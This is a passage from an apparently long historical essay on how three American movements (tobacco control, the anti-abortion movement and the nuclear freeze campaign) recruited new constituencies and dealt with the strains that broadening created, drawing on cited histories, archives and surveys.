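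Terry released the report on Saturday, January 11, 1964, to limit its effect on the stock market and get wide coverage in the Sunday papers, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. Terry's report named smoking as a cause of lung cancer in men and a probable cause in women. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* notes that across seven studies that followed people over time, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of nonsmokers.

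Specialists had heard most of this before. American Heritage attributes the report's news value more to "who said it" than to its content. Later experiments with politicians as messengers support the idea that the speaker matters. Because the industry had vetted the panel's members, it could not easily call the panel stacked. Cigarette sales fell by as much as 25% in some parts of the country, but nationally they soon began rising again.

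The report had much less effect in Congress. The 1965 labeling law required packs to warn only that smoking "may be hazardous", and it barred states from requiring anything stronger. Congress also exempted tobacco from five consumer and safety laws between 1966 and 1976 (Nathanson 1999, *Social Movements as Catalysts for Policy Change*). But the 1965 law did require annual reports on smoking and health. Few people saw the importance of this provision at the time, but the reports gave campaigners new official evidence for decades.

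### Why physicians' groups moved slowly

The American Medical Association (AMA), the main body representing US doctors, could have given the 1964 findings much more authority, but it said almost nothing about them for 15 years. Alan Blum, a physician who has long campaigned against tobacco, told the Cancer History Project that during that time the AMA took $18 million from the industry for more research.

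Money cannot explain the resistance of the early 1950s, which came before those grants began. About two-thirds of doctors smoked, by Blum's estimate, and Doll thought smoking was so common that people were less likely to suspect it was dangerous. Many doctors also distrusted statistical evidence. According to *Medicine and the Public*, they were used to laboratory and clinical evidence, and earlier British research linking cigarettes to cancer had carried little weight because it relied on statistical correlations.

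Many doctors were on the movement's side well before their association was. Nathanson cites her own earlier analysis of physicians' smoking between 1948 and 1993, which found that the medical publications had a clear effect on it. The association had to keep members who disagreed with one another, and it also risked losing grants.

### Nonsmokers and parents join

Medical warnings were about the risk to smokers themselves, so they did not rebut the liberty argument that an adult who knew the danger could still choose to smoke. In the 1970s a new group of activists answered that other people in the room had not chosen to breathe the smoke.

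In January 1971 Surgeon General Jesse Steinfeld called for a nonsmokers' bill of rights, including a ban on smoking in all "confined public places". The first Group Against Smokers' Pollution formed in Maryland the same year, independently of him. In 1973 the federal airline regulator required nonsmoking sections on commercial flights, and Arizona became the first state to restrict smoking in some public places because of the danger to nonsmokers. By 1975 an international conference on smoking had a panel on nonsmokers' rights. Bunk's *Nonsmokers, Unite!*, an excerpt from a book by the historian Sarah Milov, treats the panel as a sign that the nonsmoker had arrived as a decisive new figure.

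Most American adults did not smoke even in the 1960s, but few saw this as something they had in common. Milov argues in Jezebel's *The Rise and Fall of the Great American Cigarette* that activists "essentially invented a new constituency" before there was scientific evidence that secondhand smoke was harmful. They claimed a right to smoke-free air. This was frame transformation, since people came to regard an ordinary nuisance as a wrong done to them. It was also risky, because research might have found no harm.

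The evidence came a decade later, in 1981, when the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported on 91,540 nonsmoking wives whom his team had followed for 14 years. Those married to heavy smokers died of lung cancer at about twice the rate of those married to nonsmokers, and the risk rose with the amount the husband smoked. The tobacco industry and some independent scientists attacked the study, partly because wives who secretly smoked could have distorted the result. In 1986, after reviewing many more studies, Surgeon General C. Everett Koop concluded that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer in healthy nonsmokers. He also found that seating smokers separately in the same air space reduced nonsmokers' exposure but did not eliminate it, which weakened the case for nonsmoking sections as a compromise.

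Secondhand smoke adds far less risk than smoking does. Later official reviews estimated that living with a smoker raises a nonsmoker's risk by 20 to 30%, while Doll and Hill's figures implied a fourteenfold risk for smokers. Even so, the evidence on secondhand smoke had a larger political effect. Blum credits the 1986 report with the ban on smoking on airlines, and Shopland thinks the whole series of reports did most to make smoking unacceptable once they documented harm to nonsmokers.

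Parents became another large constituency for the movement in the 1990s. David Kessler, a pediatrician who headed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), pointed out that most smokers become addicted as teenagers, and in 1995 he called nicotine addiction a pediatric disease. Focusing on children also answered the liberty argument, since few people believe a 14-year-old has a right to take up a lifelong addiction. The FDA declared nicotine a drug and issued rules in 1996 to limit the sale and marketing of cigarettes to minors. Around the same time, health charities and foundations set up the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids to make this case in Washington.

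Gaston had also begun with children, but she asked whether boys who smoked would grow up good, while Kessler asked how companies recruited customers too young to buy cigarettes legally. Anyone, including adult smokers, could support him without disapproving of adults who smoked. Some tobacco researchers, including Stanton Glantz, worried that his argument was too easy for cigarette companies to accept. The companies could agree that smoking was for adults and run programs against underage sales without losing many customers, and presenting cigarettes as a mark of adulthood made them more attractive to teenagers.

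### Who could bargain for the coalition

By 1997 the movement was a coalition of medical charities, nonsmokers' rights groups, children's advocates, state governments and trial lawyers. They all wanted a weaker industry but had never agreed on what they would accept from it.

That spring, state attorneys general who were suing the companies for the cost of treating sick smokers began to negotiate a national settlement. Matthew Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids took part in the talks, but most of the movement did not know about them at first. Under the deal, announced in June, the companies would pay about $368 billion over 25 years and accept limits on advertising and some FDA authority over cigarettes. In return, they would get protection from class actions and from punitive damages for past conduct.

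Regulation (2015), a magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that antismoking activists objected most to the limits on lawsuits and federal regulation. Koop and Kessler led a committee of health groups that criticized the terms. The American Lung Association and Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights opposed any legal protection for the industry, while the American Cancer Society and Myers's group were more willing to see what Congress could make of the deal. Opponents thought lawsuits were finally hurting the companies and that the movement should not trade them away. Local activists who had spent 20 years winning smoking restrictions town by town also wanted to know who had authorized a Washington organization to negotiate for them.

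The proposed tobacco settlement needed an act of Congress. A Senate bill that dropped much of the industry's protection from lawsuits lost the industry's support and failed in June 1998. That November, 46 states settled with the companies for about $206 billion, with some marketing limits but no FDA authority over tobacco. The Supreme Court threw out the FDA's tobacco rules in 2000, and Congress did not give the agency power to regulate tobacco until 2009.

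Supporters of the 1997 deal can point to those lost years of regulation. Opponents can reply that the version offered would have restricted the FDA and shielded the companies permanently. It is hard to say who was right, because nobody knows what Congress would have passed if the movement had been united. Broadening had given the movement many constituencies, and with them the strength to make a powerful industry negotiate, but no member could accept an offer for the rest, and several had enough standing to help defeat one.

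### How far smoking fell, and why

About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When the U.S. Surgeon General Shocked Americans by Announcing That Smoking Kills*. National surveys put the share at a third in 1980 and a quarter in 1990. The share was 11.5% in 2021, or about 28 million people.

The movement deserves credit for only some of that decline. Research would have persuaded many people to quit without any campaign, as it did many doctors, though news alone seems to have had a limited effect. *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians* reports that cigarette consumption dropped by 6% after a large American study in 1954 and then rose again. Higher prices also discouraged smoking. Prices rose partly because of taxes that health groups had lobbied for, and partly because the companies passed on the cost of the settlements.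 Milov considers the nonsmokers' rights activists a key reason for the fall in smoking, but their restrictions spread in the same years as the taxes and the warnings, so their separate effect is difficult to measure.

Nathanson compares tobacco control with gun control to try to isolate why tobacco control succeeded more. Both movements took on popular products and rich opponents, and both started in the late 1960s or early 1970s. She credits a persuasive account of the health risk, grassroots organizing by nonsmokers and, eventually, weaknesses in the industry's position. Unlike most histories of successful movements, her comparison includes a movement that achieved less. But it covers only two cases, and they differ in other ways. For example, most smokers tell surveys that they want to quit, while gun owners rarely say anything similar about their guns.

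### The stigma moves to smokers

Some critics think modern tobacco control is the old moral crusade presented as medicine. In a commentary for the libertarian Foundation for Economic Education, one writer described advertising limits, smoking bans and the abuse of smokers as a "backdoor" prohibition that resembled the crusade against alcohol. Tate, who is more sympathetic to tobacco control, also warned that a successful reform movement carries "the seeds of a backlash".

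Defenders of tobacco control reply that the early bans stopped adults from buying cigarettes at all, while most modern rules govern where people smoke and how companies sell. The modern movement also blames manufacturers for addicting smokers when they were young. Some defenders add that social disapproval saves lives by giving people a reason to quit.

The reply works better for the laws than for how people treat smokers. In 2007 the Cleveland Clinic stopped hiring smokers, much as Montgomery Ward had refused to employ them in Gaston's day. Smoking is also now far more common among people with little money or education, so disapproval of it falls mostly on people who already have less standing. The campaign for nonsmokers' rights contributed to this. Doctors could warn about cigarettes without accusing anyone, but a movement that recruited nonsmokers as victims needed someone to blame, and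 the blame fell on smokers. Smokers now make up about a tenth of adults, so they can no longer vote such treatment down as they could in the 1920s.

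## Separating the organization from its founding church: the anti-abortion movement

American opponents of abortion deliberately sought new messengers, whereas the temperance movement never recruited the doctors who took over its case against cigarettes. The anti-abortion movement began largely within the Catholic Church. In 1972 and 1973, its leaders made their national organization independent of the bishops, partly so that critics could no longer dismiss it as Catholic. Evangelical Protestants joined the cause in large numbers, but only later and often through their own organizations.

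### A Catholic movement with a secular argument

In the nineteenth century, doctors campaigned for the first American laws against abortion and Protestant-dominated legislatures passed them, as the historian Daniel Williams explains in *The Pro-Life Movement* (2022). By the 1960s most Protestant denominations paid little attention to abortion. In 1959 the American Law Institute, a body that drafts model laws, had proposed allowing abortion after rape or incest, if doctors suspected a fetal deformity, or if the pregnancy endangered the woman's health. Legislators in California and New York introduced the first reform bills, and opponents there, most of them Catholic, formed the first state right-to-life groups.

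Typical activists were white Catholic professionals, often doctors or lawyers, and many were liberals. Williams told Christian (2017), in *The Pro-Life Movement Before Roe and Its Lessons for Today*, that Catholic Democrats had created the movement and that most of them shared the politics of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. They considered protecting the fetus part of a wider duty to help the weak. The most liberal among them also campaigned against poverty and the Vietnam War.

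The national organization depended on the church. In 1967 the bishops' conference turned to James McHugh, a priest who ran its Family Life Bureau (Karrer, *The National Right to Life Committee*, 2011). McHugh organized the National Right to Life Committee, and the bureau gave it money every year. *The Pro-Life Movement and Its First Years under Roe* (2011) dates the committee to 1967, but Williams dates it to 1968.

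The committee's case against abortion was already mostly secular. Activists cited the right to life in the Declaration of Independence and the Constitution's ban on taking life without due process. McHugh also stopped linking abortion to contraception, hoping to reach Protestants. Protestant churches had come to accept birth control from the 1930s on, and the Catholic campaign against it had made many people suspicious of any Catholic campaign about reproduction. Christianity Today, the main evangelical magazine, reported that evangelicals who issued a joint statement in 1968 thought the choice of contraceptive was "not so much a religious as a scientific and medical question".

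Despite these changes, thirteen states loosened their abortion laws between 1967 and 1970. Supporters of the new laws said that Catholics were trying to impose their church's dogma on everyone else, in violation of the separation of church and state. Many held that view on principle, but it also drew on an old distrust of Catholic power. As recently as 1960, John F. Kennedy had felt obliged to assure a meeting of Protestant ministers that his church would not direct his decisions as president. Opponents of abortion could reply that human rights were not a Catholic doctrine, but almost everyone making that reply was Catholic.

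### How the committee left the bishops

The push for independence came from Minnesota, where Marjory Mecklenburg, a Protestant, helped lead one of the strongest state groups. In July 1972 she and Lampe sent McHugh *A Tentative Plan for a National Pro-Life Organization* (Mecklenburg and Lampe, 1972), which they had drawn up with the physician Paul Andreini. Under the plan, state groups would elect delegates to a national assembly, with up to one delegate for every million residents, and would pay about $500 for each seat. Some 200 delegates would bring in $100,000 a year, so control of the organization would pass to the state groups that funded it. All voting members would sign a statement of purpose "with which both conservatives and liberals can live".

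Michael Taylor, the committee's executive secretary, thought this was premature because many states hardly had an organization yet. He also worried that a professional national body would discourage the volunteers who did most of the work. But he agreed that state and local groups should finance an independent office in Washington, and proposed that they raise $20,000 in two months to open it.

About six weeks before the Supreme Court ruled on abortion, the two sides met in a Washington hotel. The minutes, archived with Mecklenburg and Lampe's plan, record an argument about money and image. McHugh warned that the church's funds would never leave the existing committee's control, though he softened this later in the day. Fred Mecklenburg, Marjory's husband and the chairman of the board, thought a separate corporation could raise money more easily than a group that took its identity from the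 bishops' conference. Jack Willke, a physician from Ohio, wanted to keep some connection with the conference but worried that opponents would keep calling right-to-life groups "Catholic". He asked for a new name and legal identity.

Those at the meeting voted unanimously that the board should incorporate by April 1973, reconsider whom it represented and find its own money. It kept the old name. On January 22, 1973, the Supreme Court held in *Roe v. Wade* that the Constitution protects a right to abortion. Activists now wanted a constitutional amendment, so they needed a strong national organization much more urgently.

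The break was awkward. Randy Engel (1973), who ran another anti-abortion group, complained that the organizers had not invited it to the next important board meeting, in Chicago in March. McHugh deliberately stayed away and wrote to the board that his absence would give everyone more freedom. He added that the reorganization would need the support of church leaders, above all the Catholic bishops. Mildred Jefferson, a Protestant surgeon from Boston, opposed any attempt to reduce the Catholic role. In a letter from the same folder as Engel's, she argued that the committee should not let the opposition's use of religious bias influence its structure. She saw no reason to want fewer Catholics and wrote, "let other churches participate more".

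The new corporation held its founding convention in Detroit in June. The National Right to Life Committee (1973) described itself as "non-sectarian" and asked people of all faiths for help. Its manual advised local organizers to start with six or eight people from as many religious and economic backgrounds as possible. Marjory Mecklenburg held several senior posts, and Jefferson became president later in the decade. Jefferson was the first African American woman to graduate from Harvard Medical School, and she did not easily fit critics' picture of a movement run by Catholic men.

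### What independence cost and what it achieved

The committee gave up a reliable patron before it had found another. A California lawyer complained in 1973 that the board had no budget, had raised no significant money and was not cooperating enough with national church offices. State leaders who distrusted the board formed a rival group that spring, and a Massachusetts activist had to plead for a "cease fire". In its first year the committee tried to run programs in education, law, lobbying, publishing and several other fields. According to Lennard (2001), in *American Citizens Concerned for Life, Inc., Records*, it could not afford them, and in 1974 it dropped everything except the campaign for an amendment.

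The bishops kept up a parallel campaign, so critics who wanted to call the cause Catholic still had plenty of evidence. In its 1975 plan for that campaign, the National Conference of Catholic Bishops also invoked the Declaration of Independence.

Independence from the church cannot explain the movement's first successes with Protestant voters, because those came earlier. In 1970 New York legalized elective abortion through the 24th week, and by 1972 its hospitals were performing about 200,000 abortions a year. This alarmed many people who had ignored the subject. In November 1972, while the church still supported the national office in Washington, voters in Michigan and North Dakota rejected legalization. Williams reports that, according to opinion surveys, photographs of fetuses led to the Michigan result. Voters who saw the photographs may not have cared who funded the national office.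 The separation probably mattered more to Protestant leaders, who had to decide whether they could sit on a board or sign a joint letter without appearing to work for the bishops.

A national survey from the autumn of 1972 suggests that many Protestants already agreed with the movement. The University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research interviewed 2,738 people, and a Washington newspaper published the results by religion. The archive keeps the clipping with Engel's letters. The table shows the share who thought the law should never allow abortion or should allow it only when the mother's life was in danger.

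| Group | All members | Attend weekly or almost weekly | Attend rarely or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholics | 67% | 83% | 49% |
| "Establishment" Protestants | about 49% | 57% | 41% |
| "Fundamentalist" Protestants | 63% | 75% | 56% |

The "establishment" churches included Episcopalians, Presbyterians and Lutherans, and the newspaper used "fundamentalist" loosely for most other Protestants. In this second group, even people who rarely went to church were mostly opposed. They already agreed with the movement, which made them good candidates for frame bridging. But the figures probably overstate how firm the opposition was, because respondents who wanted to allow abortion after rape or for a severe fetal deformity, as many Southern Baptists did, had no answer that fit their view.

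### Southern Baptists in 1971 and 1980

The Southern Baptist Convention is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, and its delegates vote on public questions every year. Their 1971 *Resolution On Abortion* affirmed the sanctity of human life, "including fetal life", but also urged members to work for laws allowing abortion in cases of rape, incest, severe fetal deformity or likely damage to the mother's "emotional, mental, and physical health". Including emotional health made the resolution at least as permissive as the American Law Institute's proposal. In 1974, the year after *Roe*, the convention's *Resolution On Abortion And Sanctity Of Human Life* reaffirmed that position as a middle ground between "abortion on demand" and the view that all abortion is murder.

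By 1980 the Southern Baptist Convention no longer took a middle position on abortion. In that year's *Resolution On Abortion*, delegates backed a law or constitutional amendment "prohibiting abortion except to save the life of the mother" and opposed using tax money for what they called selfish, non-therapeutic abortion. According to the Southern Baptist Texan, a denominational newspaper, the wording was stronger still in 1982, and five more resolutions in the same spirit followed that decade. The change may partly reflect who was voting, since theological conservatives had begun to take control of the convention in 1979. Independent fundamentalist Baptists had long opposed abortion, according to a Christianity Today (2025) review of Williams's latest book.

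### How evangelicals entered the movement

Harold O. J. Brown, a theologian and an editor at *Christianity Today*, was one of the first prominent evangelicals to organize against *Roe*. In 1975 he and C. Everett Koop, a pediatric surgeon who later became surgeon general, helped found the Christian Action Council, which lobbied Congress and gave evangelicals their own anti-abortion organization.

In 1979 Koop and the theologian Francis Schaeffer released *Whatever Happened to the Human Race?*, a book and film series they presented to church audiences across the country. They argued that a society that had abandoned Christianity would lose its reason to value human life, and that acceptance of abortion would lead to infanticide and euthanasia. Schaeffer already had a large following among evangelicals who would have ignored a Catholic bishop.

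The same year, Jerry Falwell, a Baptist pastor in Virginia, founded the Moral Majority, a political organization for religious conservatives. It treated abortion as one sign of national decline, along with hostility to the traditional family. *Christianity Today*'s review quotes Williams as saying that the idea of a "quest to restore Christian values in the nation's law" had been less central before *Roe* and caused some debate within the movement.

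Catholics had spent a decade removing religion from their argument to appeal to Protestants. Many evangelicals joined after their own leaders put religion back in. The secular language may still have helped them work with Catholics, because the two groups could agree on a claim about rights without settling questions of theology. But the evangelicals seem to have joined because people they trusted made the case in evangelicals' own religious terms.

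### The dispute over why they joined

Historians disagree about whether the religious right formed around abortion or adopted the issue later. Balmer, in *The Real Origins of the Religious Right*, argues that segregation, not abortion, first drew evangelical leaders into politics. In the 1970s the federal government moved to deny tax exemptions to private schools that discriminated by race, including Bob Jones University. Balmer says leaders who had organized to defend these schools took up opposition to abortion around 1979 because it could mobilize far more people.

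Balmer's best evidence is how little evangelicals did after *Roe*. Religion Dispatches' *The Evangelical Abortion Myth*, an excerpt from his book, quotes a writer in a 1973 evangelical newsletter who warned that the church must never rely on the state to enforce its moral standards. As late as 1976, *Christianity Today* ran an editorial called "Is Abortion a Catholic Issue?" Paul Weyrich, a conservative strategist who helped create the Moral Majority, recalled that federal action against Christian schools brought the movement to the surface and that abortion "wasn't sufficient".

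Critics accept part of this account. *How American Evangelicals (Eventually) Became Pro-Life*, a study of Harold Brown, agrees that most evangelicals were not immediately outraged by *Roe*, but denies that their opposition began as a maneuver in 1979. The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical organization, points out that Weyrich did not mention segregation in those remarks, and argues that the court cases Balmer cites do not fit his account. Many supporters of the schools said they were defending religious freedom. In *Evangelicals and Abortion Debates in the Late 1960s and Early 1970s*, Williams finds that evangelicals discussed abortion much more before *Roe* than some historians have assumed, and that they were concerned about the campaign to legalize it.

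The two accounts conflict less if they explain different events. The 1972 survey makes it hard to believe that strategists invented evangelical opposition to abortion, since three-quarters of the most regular churchgoers in the "fundamentalist" group already favored strict laws. Brown and Koop had organized four years before the Moral Majority existed. Still, private disapproval did not produce a political movement by itself, and Weyrich was in a good position to know what finally did. But he was recalling events years later, and his testimony concerns a small group of organizers. It is weak evidence of why millions of churchgoers followed them, or of how much race mattered to those who did.

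The legal historian Mary Ziegler examines why the existing movement accepted these partners. In *After Roe* (2015), she describes activists in the 1970s as far more varied than today's and sometimes willing to look for common ground with supporters of abortion rights, for example on pregnancy discrimination. She argues that later political pressures and compromises hardened the two camps, and that *Roe* did not make this inevitable. Her account gives abortion opponents more responsibility for the alliance than Balmer's does, because they needed votes for an amendment and conservatives offered them.

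### What happened to the liberal founders

On January 11, 1973, opponents of abortion in North Dakota met to plan their next steps after winning at the polls. In an excerpt from his book *Defenders of the Unborn*, Williams reports that the program included sessions on health insurance for unwed mothers and subsidized adoption. *Roe* was decided eleven days later, and such plans soon lost priority. The national committee's 1973 statement of purpose still called for better prenatal care and social services, but a year later the committee was working only on the amendment. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Williams concluded that the turn to law undercut demands for the material help some activists thought women needed.

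That first narrowing came before most evangelicals had joined, so they were not responsible for it. Lack of money and the shock of *Roe* explain it better. But the new partners made the narrowing harder to reverse, because many of them wanted a smaller government and had no attachment to the New Deal.

Mecklenburg and her allies put their energy into American Citizens Concerned for Life, which took over several programs the committee had dropped. The group's *ACCL Philosophy and Objectives* based its case on "biological and medical evidence" and described abortion as two issues, one of "justice and rights" and one of "loving and caring". The group supported an amendment but thought it was a distant prospect, so it also sought help for pregnant women. Its honorary board included a rabbi, several Lutherans, the president of Baptists for Life, and Brown. Nominally, this was the broad coalition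 that separating from the bishops was meant to create, but the group never rivaled the committee in size or influence.

Other liberals left. Eunice Kennedy Shriver, a popular speaker at progressive anti-abortion events, and her husband Sargent thought the amendment had no realistic chance and wanted to reduce abortions through prenatal care and childcare. The movement refused to support politicians who did not endorse the amendment, whatever else they offered, and the Shrivers left it in the mid-1970s.

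The campaign for the amendment also pushed the movement toward the Republican Party. Both parties had prominent members on each side until 1976, when the Republican platform endorsed an amendment and the Democratic platform cautiously endorsed *Roe*. Ronald Reagan then became the first Republican presidential candidate to back the version activists preferred. When he could not get it passed, they turned to changing the Supreme Court, which tied them to Republican presidents and senators for decades.

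By 1980 some Catholic bishops were ready to distance themselves from anti-abortion groups to avoid tying the church to the Republican Party, according to Church Life Journal's *Catholics and the Rise and Fall of a Consistent Life Ethic*. In 1983 Cardinal Joseph Bernardin called for a "consistent ethic of life" that would join opposition to abortion with opposition to nuclear war and capital punishment. Most of the movement did not adopt this position. Catholics had also stopped fighting over contraception within the coalition, although their church's teaching had not changed.

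The partisan alliance left out potential supporters. Surveys in the 1970s found African Americans more opposed to abortion than white Catholics, yet the movement largely lost its ties to African Americans. In 2022 Williams put the share of Democrats with anti-abortion views at about 30%, while the National Right to Life Committee was in practice supporting only Republicans in congressional races.

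### Strains since *Dobbs*

In June 2022 the Supreme Court overturned *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* and let states ban abortion. The movement's partnership with the Republicans had helped end *Roe* after the campaign for a constitutional amendment failed. But the ruling also left the coalition without the goal its members agreed on, and their old differences over what should replace *Roe* became practical questions.

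The movement is divided over punishment. Many established groups want penalties only for those who provide abortions, while self-described "abolitionists" want the law to treat abortion as murder and want women prosecuted too. *Southern Baptists vote to probe leaders' sex abuse response* (Loller and Smith, 2021) reports that Southern Baptist delegates voted in 2021 for an immediate ban without exceptions. At the 2022 convention, days before *Dobbs*, abolitionists pressed for criminal penalties for women. The Conversation reports that the delegates instead resolved to stand with and pray for "abortion-vulnerable women". The denomination had sought a middle ground in 1971, but its members now disagreed about whether its position was strict enough.

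The movement's relationship with the Republican Party is also strained. In August 2022 voters in Kansas, a conservative state, rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution, and many Republican politicians concluded that strict bans would lose them elections. The party's 2024 platform left abortion law to the states, endorsed access to birth control and in vitro fertilization, and dropped the call for a constitutional amendment that had brought the movement to the party in 1976. In the fall of 2025 anti-abortion groups protested angrily when the Food and Drug Administration under President Trump approved another generic version of the abortion pill mifepristone. In January 2026 Trump told House Republicans to be flexible about the Hyde Amendment, which has restricted federal funding of abortion since 1976. Anti-abortion leaders objected again, but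 they had few Democrats left to turn to.

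## One demand for many groups: the nuclear freeze campaign

The nuclear freeze campaign, which began in 1980, kept its founders and changed what they asked for, whereas the anti-abortion movement tried to broaden by changing who ran it. The campaign proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Pacifists and other longtime critics of the military ran it, yet within four years most large American churches, 25 national unions and the voters of nine states had endorsed its demand.

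### A demand that peace groups could share

In the late 1970s, American peace groups were campaigning for many things at once. Mobilization for Survival, a large antinuclear coalition, wanted a three-year moratorium on nuclear power as well as nuclear weapons. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization, wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. Opponents could easily call a one-sided halt naive or pro-Soviet, especially after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979.

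Randall Forsberg thought these groups needed one achievable goal. In her twenties she had taken a typing job at a peace research institute in Stockholm, and what she read there led her to study defense policy at MIT, as Baker recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* (2018). In mid-1979 she suggested that peace groups unite behind two aims, a nuclear freeze and an end to military intervention abroad. By December she had dropped the second, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. She told Mobilization for Survival that if activists asked both countries to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you".

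Her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race," published in April 1980, asked the two countries for "a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment" of nuclear arms, missiles, and new aircraft built mainly to carry nuclear arms.

"Mutual" meant that the United States would stop only if the Soviet Union did, so people could support the freeze without trusting or admiring the Soviet government. This was a concession for many pacifists, who believed that the United States, having invented nuclear weapons, had a duty to dismantle its own whatever the Soviet Union did.

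The Call also described the freeze as "verifiable", because few Americans would accept a deal that relied on Soviet honesty. The campaign argued that a total shutdown would be easier to monitor than a limit, since any new production would break the agreement. In *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress, Lowenthal and Freedman (1982) agreed only in part. They wrote that the United States could easily monitor deployments and full missile tests from a distance, but that production was much harder to check without inspectors, whom the Soviet Union had often refused to admit. A political scientist told The Texas Observer (1982) that a secret stockpile of warheads could be a dangerous loophole.

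Asking for a halt instead of disarmament let people with opposite views of nuclear weapons support the same proposal. Pacifists could treat it as a first step toward abolition, while people who thought nuclear weapons prevented war could accept it because both sides would keep their arsenals. Forsberg argued that the arsenals were roughly equal, so neither side would lose by stopping. A halt would also block a new generation of missiles accurate enough to destroy the other side's weapons before they could be launched. Such missiles are dangerous in a crisis because a government that fears losing its weapons has a reason to fire first. Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, quotes the historian Henry Maar, who calls the freeze "at once both conservative and radical". Activists still make a similar demand, as in the Arms Control Association's *Call to Halt and Reverse the Nuclear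 Arms Race* (2025), which asks for a "mutual and verifiable halt".

### From Massachusetts towns to national unions

Forsberg and a fellow activist, George Sommaripa, planned to win over peace groups first, then major interest groups, then the wider public. They planned to take the freeze into elections only after that, by 1984.

Randy Kehler, who had gone to prison for resisting the Vietnam draft, helped collect 12,000 signatures to put a nuclear freeze on the November 1980 ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. It won in 59 of 62 towns. Ronald Reagan won the presidency the same day while promising a military buildup. Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that the freeze passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that voted for him. This gave activists evidence that the proposal could appeal to conservatives.

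A conference in Washington in March 1981 set up a national campaign with Kehler as coordinator. The organizers knew how they looked to outsiders, so they turned down office space offered by East Coast peace groups and chose St. Louis, in the middle of the country. They also practiced message discipline, which means keeping all parts of a movement to one agreed demand and argument. The campaign took no position on nuclear power, and its leaders avoided civil disobedience, although many members approved of it. They were less strict about the reasons people gave for supporting a freeze. Ballot measures in Michigan and New Jersey also asked the government to spend the savings on civilian needs, and New Jersey's mentioned tax cuts.

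In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for the freeze. At the same time, the Union of Concerned Scientists and Physicians for Social Responsibility, which the pediatrician Helen Caldicott had helped revive, were warning the public about nuclear war. Hundreds of national organizations endorsed the proposal, including nurses' and school administrators' associations, and many of them had never taken a position on defense. American unions had mostly been hawkish during the Cold War, but 25 national unions and their federation, the AFL-CIO, backed the freeze. By November 1983, more than 370 city councils and one or both houses of 23 state legislatures also supported it.

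These endorsements required little of the endorsers, since a city council could pass a resolution on Soviet missiles without giving anything up. The campaign also grew partly because Reagan administration officials talked about fighting and surviving a nuclear war. In a Gallup poll from September 1981, 70% of Americans thought nuclear war was a real possibility. Forsberg's proposal gave frightened people something simple to ask for, but it might have attracted far fewer supporters in a calmer year.

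### What the churches supplied

Religious groups were involved from the beginning, when three of them, including the Quakers' committee, published the Call jointly with Forsberg's institute. Almost every major religious body except the fundamentalist denominations later supported a freeze, including the National Council of Churches and the Synagogue Council of America.

Congregations gave the campaign places to meet and a ready weekly audience. The Cathedral of Saint John the Divine in New York hosted speakers on disarmament, and Universalists advertised a Sunday service called "The Nuclear Freeze and You". The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) opposed the campaign but acknowledged that influential churchmen had attracted many supporters who would not otherwise have joined a disarmament movement.

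Respectability may have mattered most. In April 1982 a White House aide, Red Cavaney, warned in a memo that activist clergy and churchgoers would give the campaign "thoughtful moral weight". He advised against ridiculing its supporters because their beliefs might be rooted in morality.

Evangelical leaders were divided over the freeze. Billy Graham, the country's best-known evangelist, spoke in favor of it. Jerry Falwell of the Moral Majority bought newspaper advertisements against "freezeniks" and "unilateral disarmers", but Maar cites a Gallup poll in which evangelicals favored a freeze by more than three to one. In March 1983 Reagan argued against the freeze in a speech to the National Association of Evangelicals, in which he also called the Soviet Union an "evil empire".

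The Catholic bishops worried the White House more, because Reagan had beaten Jimmy Carter among Catholics by only one point in 1980. Their 1983 pastoral letter, *The Challenge of Peace*, condemned talk of winnable nuclear war and accepted nuclear deterrence only as a step toward disarmament. It called for "immediate bilateral agreements" to halt the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons systems. Wittner counts the church among the campaign's endorsers, but Cortright points out that the letter did not explicitly endorse the freeze proposal, so the bishops could support the campaign's demand without taking responsibility for the campaign itself.

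The bishops' letter also condemned abortion and asked peace activists who disagreed to reconsider. An anonymous memo that circulated in the administration in December 1982 had recommended using the abortion issue to draw Catholics away from the bishops' position on nuclear weapons.

The churches also changed the argument. Forsberg's case rested on the balance of forces, while many clergy asked whether a country could rightly threaten to kill millions of civilians. That question reached people who would never compare missile counts, but it also implied more than a freeze, because if the threat itself is wrong, a country should not keep a frozen arsenal either. The Heritage Foundation seized on this, arguing that the clergy's moral premise required unilateral disarmament, which the word "mutual" in the campaign's demand was supposed to rule out. But not all clergy accepted the premise. Cardinal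 Terence Cooke of New York called deterrence "morally tolerable" as long as the country was sincerely seeking something better.

### The march and the votes of 1982

On June 12, 1982, demonstrators marched to Central Park in New York under the slogan "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs". Most accounts put the crowd at 750,000 to a million people, although an FBI official told Congress it was about 500,000. Even by the lowest estimate, it was one of the largest demonstrations in American history up to then. The campaign also delivered petitions with 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions at the United Nations.

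Wisconsin voters approved a freeze measure in September. In November eight of nine states did the same, along with the District of Columbia and most of the cities and counties that voted on it. *Nuclear freeze referendum OK'd in eight states* (Jagoda, 1982) reported an average margin of 60% to 40%. Baker puts the total vote at 18 million, and about a third of the electorate lived in places with a freeze measure on the ballot.

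Support varied a good deal by state. New Jersey's measure won 66%, according to Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*. California's measure, which called for a halt "in a way that can be checked and verified by both sides", won only 52.3%, according to UC Law SF (1982), after Reagan went there to attack the freeze. Arizona was the only state to vote no, on a measure that would also have created an annual "Peace Sunday".

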